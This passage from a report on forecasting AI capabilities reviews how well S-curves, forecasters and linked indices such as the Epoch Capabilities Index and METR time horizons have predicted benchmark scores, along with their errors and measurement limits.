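Wagenvoort says the asymmetric curve's errors at the 5% cut are typically within a factor of two, but the results are closer to a factor of two and a half. That is still impressive for forecasts that sometimes reach many decades ahead, but it is far from a precision of a few percent.

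Wagenvoort prefers the asymmetric curve, even though the Gompertz curve had smaller errors from 10% onwards. He attributes the Gompertz curve's advantage to a downward bias that cancels other errors. This is plausible for early forecasts, since the typical Gompertz forecast at the 5% cut was about half the actual value. But at the 50% cut the Gompertz curve had the smallest bias of the three, with forecasts about 13% too high, compared with 35% for the asymmetric curve. The evidence for the asymmetric curve is therefore much stronger early in a technology's growth than halfway through.

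### Ranges and dates

Forecast ranges are calibrated if they contain the actual value as often as stated, so 90% ranges should contain it nine times in ten. Too many technologies in the backtest grew faster than the ranges allowed, so the researchers widened the ranges, mostly upwards.

At the 5% cut, stretching the forecasts reduced the largest gap between stated and observed frequencies from 30 percentage points to 14. The amount of stretching was chosen using the same 120 technologies, but leaving out each one in turn gave almost the same result. Forecasts for simulated technologies that followed the model exactly needed hardly any stretching, so the extra width mainly compensated for real technologies departing from the curve.

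A second backtest is more like forecasting a test score, because the ceiling is treated as known. The researchers took each technology's ceiling from its full history, estimated the curve's speed and timing from early data alone, and predicted when the technology would reach various shares of the ceiling. The table shows how many years after the actual date the median prediction fell.

| Early data end at | 25% of ceiling | 50% | 75% | 90% |
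|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of ceiling | 4.7 | 7.9 | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| 10% of ceiling | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

Every median prediction was late, even though these forecasters had the right ceiling and so avoided the bias from estimating it. In the first backtest, the growth rates estimated at the 5% cut were typically about 75% of those estimated from the full histories, which makes the takeover time about a third too long. Wagenvoort suspects that the model describes the random errors in early data badly.

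The ranges around these dates were also too narrow. When forecasts used data up to 10% of the ceiling, the 90% range for the halfway date contained the actual year for only 45% of technologies. Widening the range raised this to 76%.

### Nuclear power and other hard cases

The backtest is easier than real forecasting because all 120 technologies had succeeded well enough to come close to a ceiling, and because the researchers used the full histories to choose the shape of the curve and one setting for the random errors. They got similar results with 154 technologies, after restoring series they had removed partly on judgement, but this larger set still leaves out technologies that stalled early.

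Nuclear power, which isn't among the 120, suggests how such cases would affect the results. With data up to 1974, when nuclear power had been growing by about 30% a year, the median forecast for 2024 was around 11,000 terawatt-hours. The actual figure was about 2,500, which fell inside the 95% range only because the range was very wide. Growth slowed after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and a forecast made with data up to 1984 was reasonably accurate, even though the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima came later.

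Gas and hydropower output kept growing with total energy demand after their market shares had levelled off, and it rose above the forecast range. Forecasts of their shares did better, which is encouraging for forecasts of test scores, because a test has a fixed number of questions. But some actual shares still fell outside the 95% range. Wagenvoort thinks this is because the model's random errors shrink to zero near the ceiling, while real shares continue to fluctuate. A forecaster who uses the same kind of model for a nearly saturated test may be overconfident for the same reason.

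### Forecasting one to three years ahead

These studies can't be combined into one hit rate for substitution models. They measured different things (market shares, paper counts, events and dates) over horizons from three years to several decades, and most of the S-curve tests left out technologies that failed. Even for the three energy forecasts, the hit rate depends on how much error is allowed. None was within 5 points of the outcome, two were within 15 points, and one was within a factor of two.

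The number of years ahead is also a poor guide to how difficult a forecast is. In the worked example, a test whose best score rises from 20% to 50% in a year has a takeover time of 3.2 years. Three years on that test cover as much of the curve as 28 years for a technology with a takeover time of 30 years. A three-year forecast of a fast-moving test is therefore a long-range forecast, and little can be inferred about its likely error from the 36% median error for paper counts over three years.

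The record supports using an S-curve for a central estimate one year ahead, when the best score is well above the floor and below the ceiling. The range around that estimate should be wider than the fitting program's, because 90% ranges for the halfway date contained fewer than half of the outcomes before the researchers widened them. Two or three years ahead, the choice of curve and changes in the pace of progress matter more, so a single date is hard to justify. The forecaster should also compare the result with a simple baseline, such as assuming the score will rise by as many points as it did last year.

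Forecasts from very low scores need the most caution, because they may be late as well as imprecise. If the best score is 5% and the fitted logit slope is 1.386 a year, the fitted line reaches 90% after 3.7 years. But if the fitted slope is only 75% of the true one, as it typically was for technologies at this stage, the score reaches 90% after 2.8 years, and a developer that timed its safeguards by the fitted line would be eleven months late.

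## How well AI benchmark scores have been forecast

AI benchmark scores change so quickly that the outcomes of even recent forecasts are already known. Some forecasters fitted curves to earlier scores, and others relied on judgement.

### The forecasts of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest to forecast the best scores on four AI tests as of June 30 in each of the next four years. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prizes of $5,000 per question. The two most notable tests were MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

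When the best MATH score was 6.9%, the forecasters predicted scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU for June 2022. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In* that both were far out in the tails of the forecast distributions. The forecasters hadn't expected models to pass 50% on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly optimistic. They did better on two computer-vision tests, guessing somewhat too low on one and somewhat too high on the other.

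The MATH forecast looks worse than it was because Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, and because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, for a MATH forecast without that limit. The score reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

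Forecasting went better the next year. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that these results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's July 2022 forecasts. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5%, again much too low.

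Extrapolating from the first year of progress on MATH would have overestimated the June 2023 score by more than 20 points. The logit of the best score rose by 2.6 between August 2021 and June 2022 but by only 0.8 over the following year, so extending the first year's slope gives a forecast of more than 90%. Steinhardt had instead listed specific ways to raise the score, such as fine-tuning on more data, and estimated how many points each might add. Most of these improvements happened.

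### One-step and two-step curve fits

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of fitting curves before making their forecasts. The two one-step methods fit a logistic curve directly to the best scores, plotted against either release date or training compute. The four two-step methods first fit a straight line from date or compute to a general measure of ability, then fit a logistic curve from that measure to the test score.

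They tried two measures of ability, PC-1 and Elo rating. PC-1 is a weighted combination of a model's scores on several tests, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The Elo rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

If ability rises in a straight line over time, the two-step methods give a logistic curve in time, just as the one-step methods do. But the two-step methods can estimate the second step from every model that has taken the test, instead of only the few that set records.

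The backtest used 38 models and six tests. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the error for record-setting models in percentage points, measured as root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses.

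| Measure of ability | Forecast from training compute | Forecast from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (one-step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using PC-1 as an intermediate step cut the error of the date-based forecast by about a third. The differences are noisy because few models set records. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so an error of 8 or 9 points is a best case for a forecast a year ahead.

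For their own forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo, because release dates and Elo ratings are public for nearly all leading models. They forecast January 2026 scores on three tests of models that work with tools. SWE-bench Verified covers software repairs, and Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench sets open-ended problems in machine-learning research, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and human experts get 1.

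The table compares the forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025, which come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Test | Forecast with a simple setup | Forecast with the best setups | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The actual scores can fairly be compared only with the forecasts for the best setups. Of those forecasts, the one for SWE-bench was 6 points too high and the one for Cybench was 16 points too low. RE-Bench had no such forecast, so better elicitation may explain part of the miss there. The RE-Bench result is also less certain, because the score of 1.13 covers only five of the benchmark's seven problems.

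All three forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change. The best scores around the start of 2025 were 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, 35% on Cybench and 0.61 on RE-Bench, so assuming no change would have been wrong by 9 points, 47 points and 0.52 respectively. On SWE-bench Verified, the curve's forecast was only 3 points closer.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast dates. They expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, though memorised answers and faulty questions make scores that high hard to interpret. For RE-Bench, the team's best guess was that AI would reach the experts' level in December 2026, about a year later than it did. The actual date was within their 95% range, but that range ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is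 too wide to be useful for planning.

The method proved too conservative on Cybench and RE-Bench. The forecasters had warned that it might be, because nearly all their data came from before models learned to reason at length before answering.

### Curves based on training compute

Zhang and colleagues tested S-curves on far more models, using training compute instead of dates. Each curve was meant to have 98% of models scoring below it. Among the next quarter's models, the actual share differed from 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points across six tests. A more flexible curve missed by 2.4 points and a flat line that ignored compute missed by 3.6, so much of the apparent accuracy comes from the target being easy to hit.

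These checks covered only models whose training compute was within the range of the earlier data, so they provide little evidence about the largest new models, which matter most for dangerous capabilities.

A longer check used another 2,400 open models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old curves still lay above the best scores on most tests, but not on the hardest MATH problems. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best score a model with 13 billion parameters (small by current standards) could reach on those problems rose from 3% to 94% over the whole period. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU that depends more on knowledge, it rose only from 15% to 52%. A curve based on compute may therefore stay accurate for longer on tests of knowledge than on tests of reasoning.

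Forecasters usually can't draw such a curve for the leading companies' models. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) found no training-compute figure for 19 of 27 closed models, including every one released in 2026.

### Forecasts by people

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in general forecasting. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares some of the predictions with the outcomes. This table shows the average probability each group gave to the AI progress that occurred:

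| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading test) score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't sceptical of all new technology.

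Across the 38 resolved questions, individual participants did not beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. This is only limited support for curve fitting, because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which simple rules predict well.

Forecasts of benchmark scores were more accurate in a later survey. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. The survey ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025), so the respondents had almost the same information as Pimpale and colleagues. The respondents also expected fast progress in general, and half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

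The last column shows how often the 80% ranges that respondents gave contained the actual score.

| Test | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Actual score | Ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
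| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |

The ranges contained the actual score 81% of the time on average, almost exactly as often as intended. But five tests in a single year are a small sample, and if progress had been unusually slow, most of the ranges could have missed the actual scores at the same time.

Neither people's forecasts nor those from curves were clearly more accurate on the three tests that had both. Their errors were nearly equal on SWE-bench Verified, the curve was 4 points closer on Cybench, and people were much closer on RE-Bench. Both were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. Some respondents had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, since these might suggest that a model was dangerous, so their forecasts were about what companies would disclose as well as what their models could do.

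Respondents also reacted too strongly to single results. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24%. The median forecast went from about 30% below the eventual score before the announcement to about 10% above it afterwards.

Changes in measurement made some of these comparisons less exact. OpenAI had measured o3's FrontierMath score itself, but Epoch AI, whose scores are often lower, ran the tests that settled the forecast. OSWorld's makers replaced or changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period. Costa argues that a dated forecast should therefore specify the version of the test and how testers will run it.

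The survey also asked about OpenAI's own risk ratings, which are closer to what policymakers need. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, and a 65% chance of the same increase for model autonomy. OpenAI made both changes. It also raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which the median respondent had given only a 30% chance. Answering 50% to all three questions would have earned a Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) of 0.25, about the same as the median respondent's 0.26. Three questions are too few to measure skill, but the respondents' success in forecasting test scores didn't carry over to the biological threshold.

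Although some forecasts have underestimated AI progress, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 review of 64 resolved questions that found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had overestimated it.

### Expert virologists and the risk of an epidemic

The largest forecasting error was on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting of laboratory experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. The median respondent expected this only after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute then worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to compare models with the teams, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025,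 more than five years earlier than the median forecast.

Respondents also estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's estimates:

| Scenario | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
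| AI matches the top virology team | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards against misuse of models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The first condition has since come true, so a reader who trusts the conditional estimate should now put the risk at 1.5%. But the experts had thought the condition unlikely before 2030, so some may have raised their estimates because such fast progress would imply other dangerous abilities too. A match on a written test also doesn't show that novices can do the laboratory work.

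Nobody can check these risk estimates soon. A year without an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% under one estimate and 98.5% under the other, so it would barely help to show which is more accurate. The experts' error about the test date is a reason to distrust their sense of how fast AI is improving, but it is little evidence of whether they judged the danger of a given ability correctly.

### A constant slope on Humanity's Last Exam

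Recent scores show that forecasters may have little time. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 gives the model's scores on Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the model's score on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test.

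| Test | First score | Score in November 2026 | Rise in logit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2% | 1.9 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% | 3.1 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (March 2026) | 79% | over 8.8 |

A rise of 1.9 a year corresponds to a takeover time of 2.3 years, while a rise of 8.8 corresponds to six months. The ARC-AGI-3 figure is imprecise because the starting score was close to zero. If the starting score was 0.2% instead of 1%, the rise was over 11 a year.

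The best score can also depend on a single model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, 9 points below Claude Fable 5.2. On the Remote Labor Index, two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21% in Anthropic's table, half of Fable's score. A forecaster who predicted the field's overall trend perfectly could therefore miss the best score by 20 points because one company released its model a little earlier or later.

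Humanity's Last Exam has an intermediate score, so its scores can be used to test whether a constant logit slope would have worked. University of Sydney (2026) lists scores of 8% for OpenAI's o1, the best model in early 2025, and 2.7% for GPT-4o. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), leading models then gained 30 percentage points in a year, which puts the best score at about 38% at the start of 2026.

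The logit of 8% is −2.44 and the logit of 38% is −0.49, so the slope for that year was 1.95. Ten months later, in November 2026, the constant-slope forecast is

−0.49 + 1.95 × 10/12 = 1.14,

which corresponds to a score of 76%. The actual score was 74.2%, so the error was less than 2 points. A straight line through the percentages gives 63%, which is 11 points too low.

The close match is partly luck. The start of 2026 is an approximate date for the middle score, and moving that date two months later lowers the forecast to about 65%. The November score also came from a model with tools. The test's makers had rejected every question the leading models of the time could answer, so the earliest scores were low by design and some of the first year's gain may not reflect general progress. Still, someone who applied the simplest S-curve in January 2026 would have been close, whereas the same method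 failed on MATH in 2022. The method couldn't have helped when the test was new, because estimating a slope takes at least two scores.

### What predicts saturation

A forecaster may only want to know how long a test will remain useful. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for properties that predict saturation in 60 text-based tests. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error of that gap:

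index = exp(−(gap/standard error)²).

The saturation index is 1 when the five best models are tied, and close to 0 when their scores are far apart. Of the 60 tests, 29 had high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues calculated it as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions, to stop a few enormous tests from dominating the results. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 91%. If the test is treated as having 20 questions, its index is 0.78, which counts as high. With all 400 questions, the index is 0.007, in the lowest of their five categories. When they used the actual number of questions for all 60 tests, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same category. The ranking of tests changed little, so it is more trustworthy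 than the number of saturated tests.

The index also ignores how high the scores are. A benchmark on which five models all score 10% would count as highly saturated, even though it could become useful again as soon as a better model arrives.

Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among tests less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend wasn't statistically significant on its own, but age was a predictor in a model that included the other properties. Tests with more questions were less saturated, partly because the index uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

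Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference to how long a test lasted, though only four of the 60 tests were private. It also made no detectable difference whether models chose from listed options or wrote their own answers. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than others of the same age. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI as an example of a test that stayed useful, but scores on its third edition have since risen from under 1% to 79% in eight months.

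These results are too weak to predict when a test will saturate. However, the high share of saturated tests among those less than two years old suggests that a new test may not separate the best models for two years.

### The direction and size of errors

Nine of the forecasts above predicted a percentage score about a year ahead: the three by Hypermind's forecasters, two of the curve fits and four of the survey medians. Their median error was 13 percentage points, or 0.57 on the logit scale. At the rate scores rose on Humanity's Last Exam, that is three to four months of progress. The median error is only a rough guide, because several of the forecasts concern the same tests in the same year. Including the 2023 forecasts by Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd, which were both close, would probably lower it.

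Seven of the nine forecasts were too low, though the one for FrontierMath missed by less than a percentage point. The two that were too high were both for SWE-bench Verified, where the best score had already passed 70%. The largest miss, 38 points, was on MATH, where scores had started at 6.9%. Forecasters seem to underestimate growth most when it starts from a low score, which the backtests on older technologies also showed.

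Errors were much larger in forecasts of when a distant milestone would arrive. Models passed 50% on MATH three years earlier than expected and matched the virologists at least five years early. Other such forecasts have not yet resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of superforecasters expect a score of at least 60% on a hard programming test by 2030, while the median forecast is low.

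For forecasts one year ahead, eight of the nine errors were no larger than about 1 on the logit scale. If the central forecast is 60%, an error of 1 in either direction gives a range of 36% to 80%. Because most of the errors were underestimates, a developer deciding when to prepare safeguards should plan for a score in the upper half of the range.

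## Measures without a 100% limit

Forecasters can avoid some of the problems with saturated tests by measuring ability on a scale with no upper limit. Researchers have built such scales mainly by linking many tests together, so that harder tests can still measure progress as easier ones saturate, or by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete.

### Linking many tests

The best-known linked scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI calculates it with the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which its researchers published with colleagues from Google DeepMind in December 2025. The method gives each model one ability and each test a difficulty and a slope, and relates them with the S-shaped formula used earlier for single tests. Models with scores on several tests link those tests to each other.

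Suppose models P and Q take an easy test and a hard one, while a newer model, R, takes only the hard one.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 5% |
| Q | 88% | 50% |
| R | not tested | 82% |

Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, so the scale needs a chosen zero. It also needs a unit. *Rosetta Stone* sets both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. If the easy test is given those values here, each model's ability is the logit of its score on that test, which is 0 for P and 1.99 for Q.

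On the hard test, the logit rises from −2.94 for P to 0 for Q over 1.99 units of ability, so the test's slope is 2.94/1.99 = 1.48. Q scored exactly 50%, so the test's difficulty equals Q's ability, 1.99. R's score has a logit of 1.52, which puts R's ability 1.52/1.48 = 1.03 units above Q's, at 3.02. The formula predicts that R would score 95% on the easy test, which it never took.

The calculation needs both P and Q. If only Q had taken both tests, the hard test's slope would be unknown, and R's lead over Q could be 1.52 units (with a slope of 1) or 0.51 (with a slope of 3). The result also depends on P's score of 5%, which is close to the floor. R's lead would be 0.87 units if P had scored 3%, and 1.17 if P had scored 7%. On a test of 100 questions, two lucky guesses by an old model can therefore change a new model's estimated progress by about 15%.

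Real fits average over many such links. Epoch AI now uses 59 tests and reports scores for 264 models, leaving out any with fewer than four results. It also corrects scores for guessing and for faulty questions. An early version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of its main problems, so Epoch AI treats 57% as a perfect score. A raw score of 40% then becomes 70%, and its logit rises from −0.41 to 0.86. An error in a test's estimated ceiling therefore still affects the index, although the other tests reduce its effect.

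The index can rise without limit only if someone keeps writing harder tests. If R had answered every question on the hard test correctly, the data would give only a lower limit on its ability. However, *Rosetta Stone* warns that it probably overestimates the difficulty of new tests, because few models have yet scored well on them.

A single overall index also doesn't show whether a model is stronger in some fields than in others. Claude models did better than predicted on the software test SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on a test of recognising places in images. A developer's model could therefore cross a threshold in one field while its overall index was unremarkable.

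### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which rates a model by how long people take to do the tasks it succeeds at 50% of the time.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. It then runs each model several times on every task (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives the number as about eight) and fits a logistic curve to the results:

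chance of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here t is the task's length and h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls each time the task length doubles. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the expression inside σ equals ln 4, or about 1.386. With a β of 0.7, that length is about two doublings below h, so a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about 10 hours.

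A model can reliably complete some tasks near its 50% horizon and reliably fail others of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic marking. People who know a project well would finish equivalent work faster than METR's contractors, who start without that knowledge.

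The growth rate depends on the period and the tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the doubling times:

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimates in the first row agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest doubling time as about 3.6 months, or 110 days. It covers METR's November 20 update, in which recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The models still fell short of people on work that calls for judgement and has no checkable answer.

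These rates give different forecast dates. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a month of work (167 hours) takes 2.06 doublings. That takes six months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, over seven months if it doubles every 110 days, and thirteen months if it doubles every 196 days.

Estimates of how long tasks take people are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in those times and for people's failed attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is equivalent to 4.3 months at the latest growth rate. A forecast that models will reach a one-month horizon in seven months could therefore be off by that much even if its growth rate is right.

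### A ceiling made of tasks

Time horizons have no upper limit, but METR can only measure them up to the length of the longest tasks in its collection. Once a model completes nearly all the long tasks, its horizon is hard to measure because, as with a perfect test score, the results don't show how much more the model could do.

Suppose the ten longest tasks in the collection are 16-hour tasks. With a β of 0.7, a model with a 32-hour horizon should complete 6.7 of them on average, and a model with a 64-hour horizon should complete 8.0. Chance alone gives each model's count a standard deviation of more than one task, so the results can't reliably distinguish two models whose horizons differ by a factor of two.

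METR reached this point in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. Anticipating this problem, it had raised the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31 in January, but it had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Even with the larger collection, the upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate.

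The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks, which raises the ceiling but makes it harder to measure how long the tasks take humans. Having three experts attempt ten 200-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours of paid work. The update also says that AI R&D-relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

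### How the index's forecast has fared

*Rosetta Stone* extended the index's growth of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) to forecast an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. The same method, applied to data up to September 2024, gave slightly low forecasts for the following year, when reasoning models arrived.

The 2028 forecast hasn't resolved, but the time horizons allow a rough check along the way. *Rosetta Stone* found that ability predicts the horizon well (R² = 0.85) through the formula

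horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58),

where C is ability. Counting back from 4.4 at 0.55 units a year gives an ability of 3.35 in November 2026. The formula converts that into 39 hours, which is almost exactly the work week METR reported.

Some of this agreement is luck. The formula came from models with time horizons of a few hours at most, and METR has changed its tasks since then. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months corresponds to 0.63 units a year, near the top of the forecast's interval, so progress may be slightly faster than forecast. The two scales also aren't independent, because METR's time horizons are now one of the 59 tests in the index. Still, one year into a three-year forecast, extending the index in a straight line has been much more accurate than most of the 2021 and 2022 forecasts of individual test scores.

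### The objection about equal intervals

In August 2026 the researcher Gregory Lewis objected that neither scale shows how much better one model is than another. Temperature is an interval scale because each degree on a thermometer marks the same increase in heat. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. The existing measures can rank models, but the distances between them come from the statistician's assumptions.

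The index assumes a logistic curve. Scores of 50%, 88% and 98.2% are spaced two units apart on the logit scale. On the probit scale, which assumes a bell curve, the first gap is 1.18 and the second 0.92. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared the transforms and showed that test data hardly favour one over the other.

Time horizons can be compared in hours or on a logarithmic scale, and the choice affects how large an advance appears. Lewis's example is the step from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, with 719. If ability is proportional to hours, this update was a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, it was 1.3 doublings. In Lewis's view, the exponential curve of time horizons and the nearly straight line of the index show the same progress on different vertical axes.

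A small acceleration in an index can disappear when the scale changes. Suppose an index is 2.0, 2.5 and 3.1 in three successive years. Its yearly gain rises from 0.5 to 0.6, an acceleration of 20%. Taking the logarithm of each value keeps the models in the same order, but the gains become 0.223 and 0.215, a slight slowdown. If the last value were 3.45, the yearly gain would nearly double, and the logarithms would still show a 44% acceleration. A large acceleration is harder to remove with a smooth change of scale, though a scale with a kink in the right place could still do it.

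Lewis suspects such a kink in 2024, when the index's growth roughly doubled. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning also appeared that year, and they suited the new reasoning models. METR's shortest tasks come from a different collection than its longer ones, so a kink could appear in time horizons too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration in a measure built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training hasn't focused on those conditions.

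Comparing companies can test this idea. If the scale has a kink at a fixed point, every company's trend should bend at the same score, whatever the date. According to a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's running thread, OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. *Rosetta Stone* put OpenAI's o1 at 2.28 and Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, at 2.26. Anthropic's models thus reached the region where OpenAI's trend had bent, but Anthropic's trend did not bend there. This counts against a fixed kink as the whole explanation. However, the data are sparse, and tests that favour one company's strengths could still distort its trend.

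The objection is weaker against a forecast of a crossing date. A model reaches an ability of 3.5 on the same day that it reaches the equivalent horizon of 69 hours, so relabelling the axis doesn't change the date. But the forecast depends on which scale the forecaster uses to draw a straight line. If the index was 2.0 last year and is 2.5 now, a straight line through those values reaches 3.5 in two years. A straight line through their logarithms gets there in a year and a half. If the forecaster converts the values to minutes with *Rosetta Stone*'s formula first, a straight line takes 46 years.

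Past data can rule out the last of these, since horizons have clearly not grown by a constant number of minutes. Forecasting can therefore work without equal intervals if past progress on the scale has been regular and the threshold is close enough that the remaining candidates agree. The first two lines, for example, cross a threshold of 2.6 within two weeks of each other. The forecaster must also know which score corresponds to the dangerous ability, and neither scale provides that.

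### Speed of progress as a trigger

Developers worry that AI will automate AI research and speed up its own improvement, and for this threshold the growth rate itself is the warning sign. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a common minimum threshold for this risk that companies could share and outsiders could audit. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the paper starts from expected harm, but automated research has no single route to harm and could make several other dangers worse. The paper therefore proposes measuring AI progress, establishing its normal rate, and checking whether a new model breaks the trend. It concludes that this approach already covers the wording used by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

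Anthropic ran a slope analysis for Claude Mythos Preview, its leading model of April 2026. A slope analysis fits one line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. A ratio of 2 means progress has doubled in speed.

One model isn't enough to establish that the rate of progress has changed. Mythos Preview might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after falling behind. The model's price suggested that it was unusually large, and a developer that makes one big increase in training compute gets future progress early but can't repeat the increase every few months.

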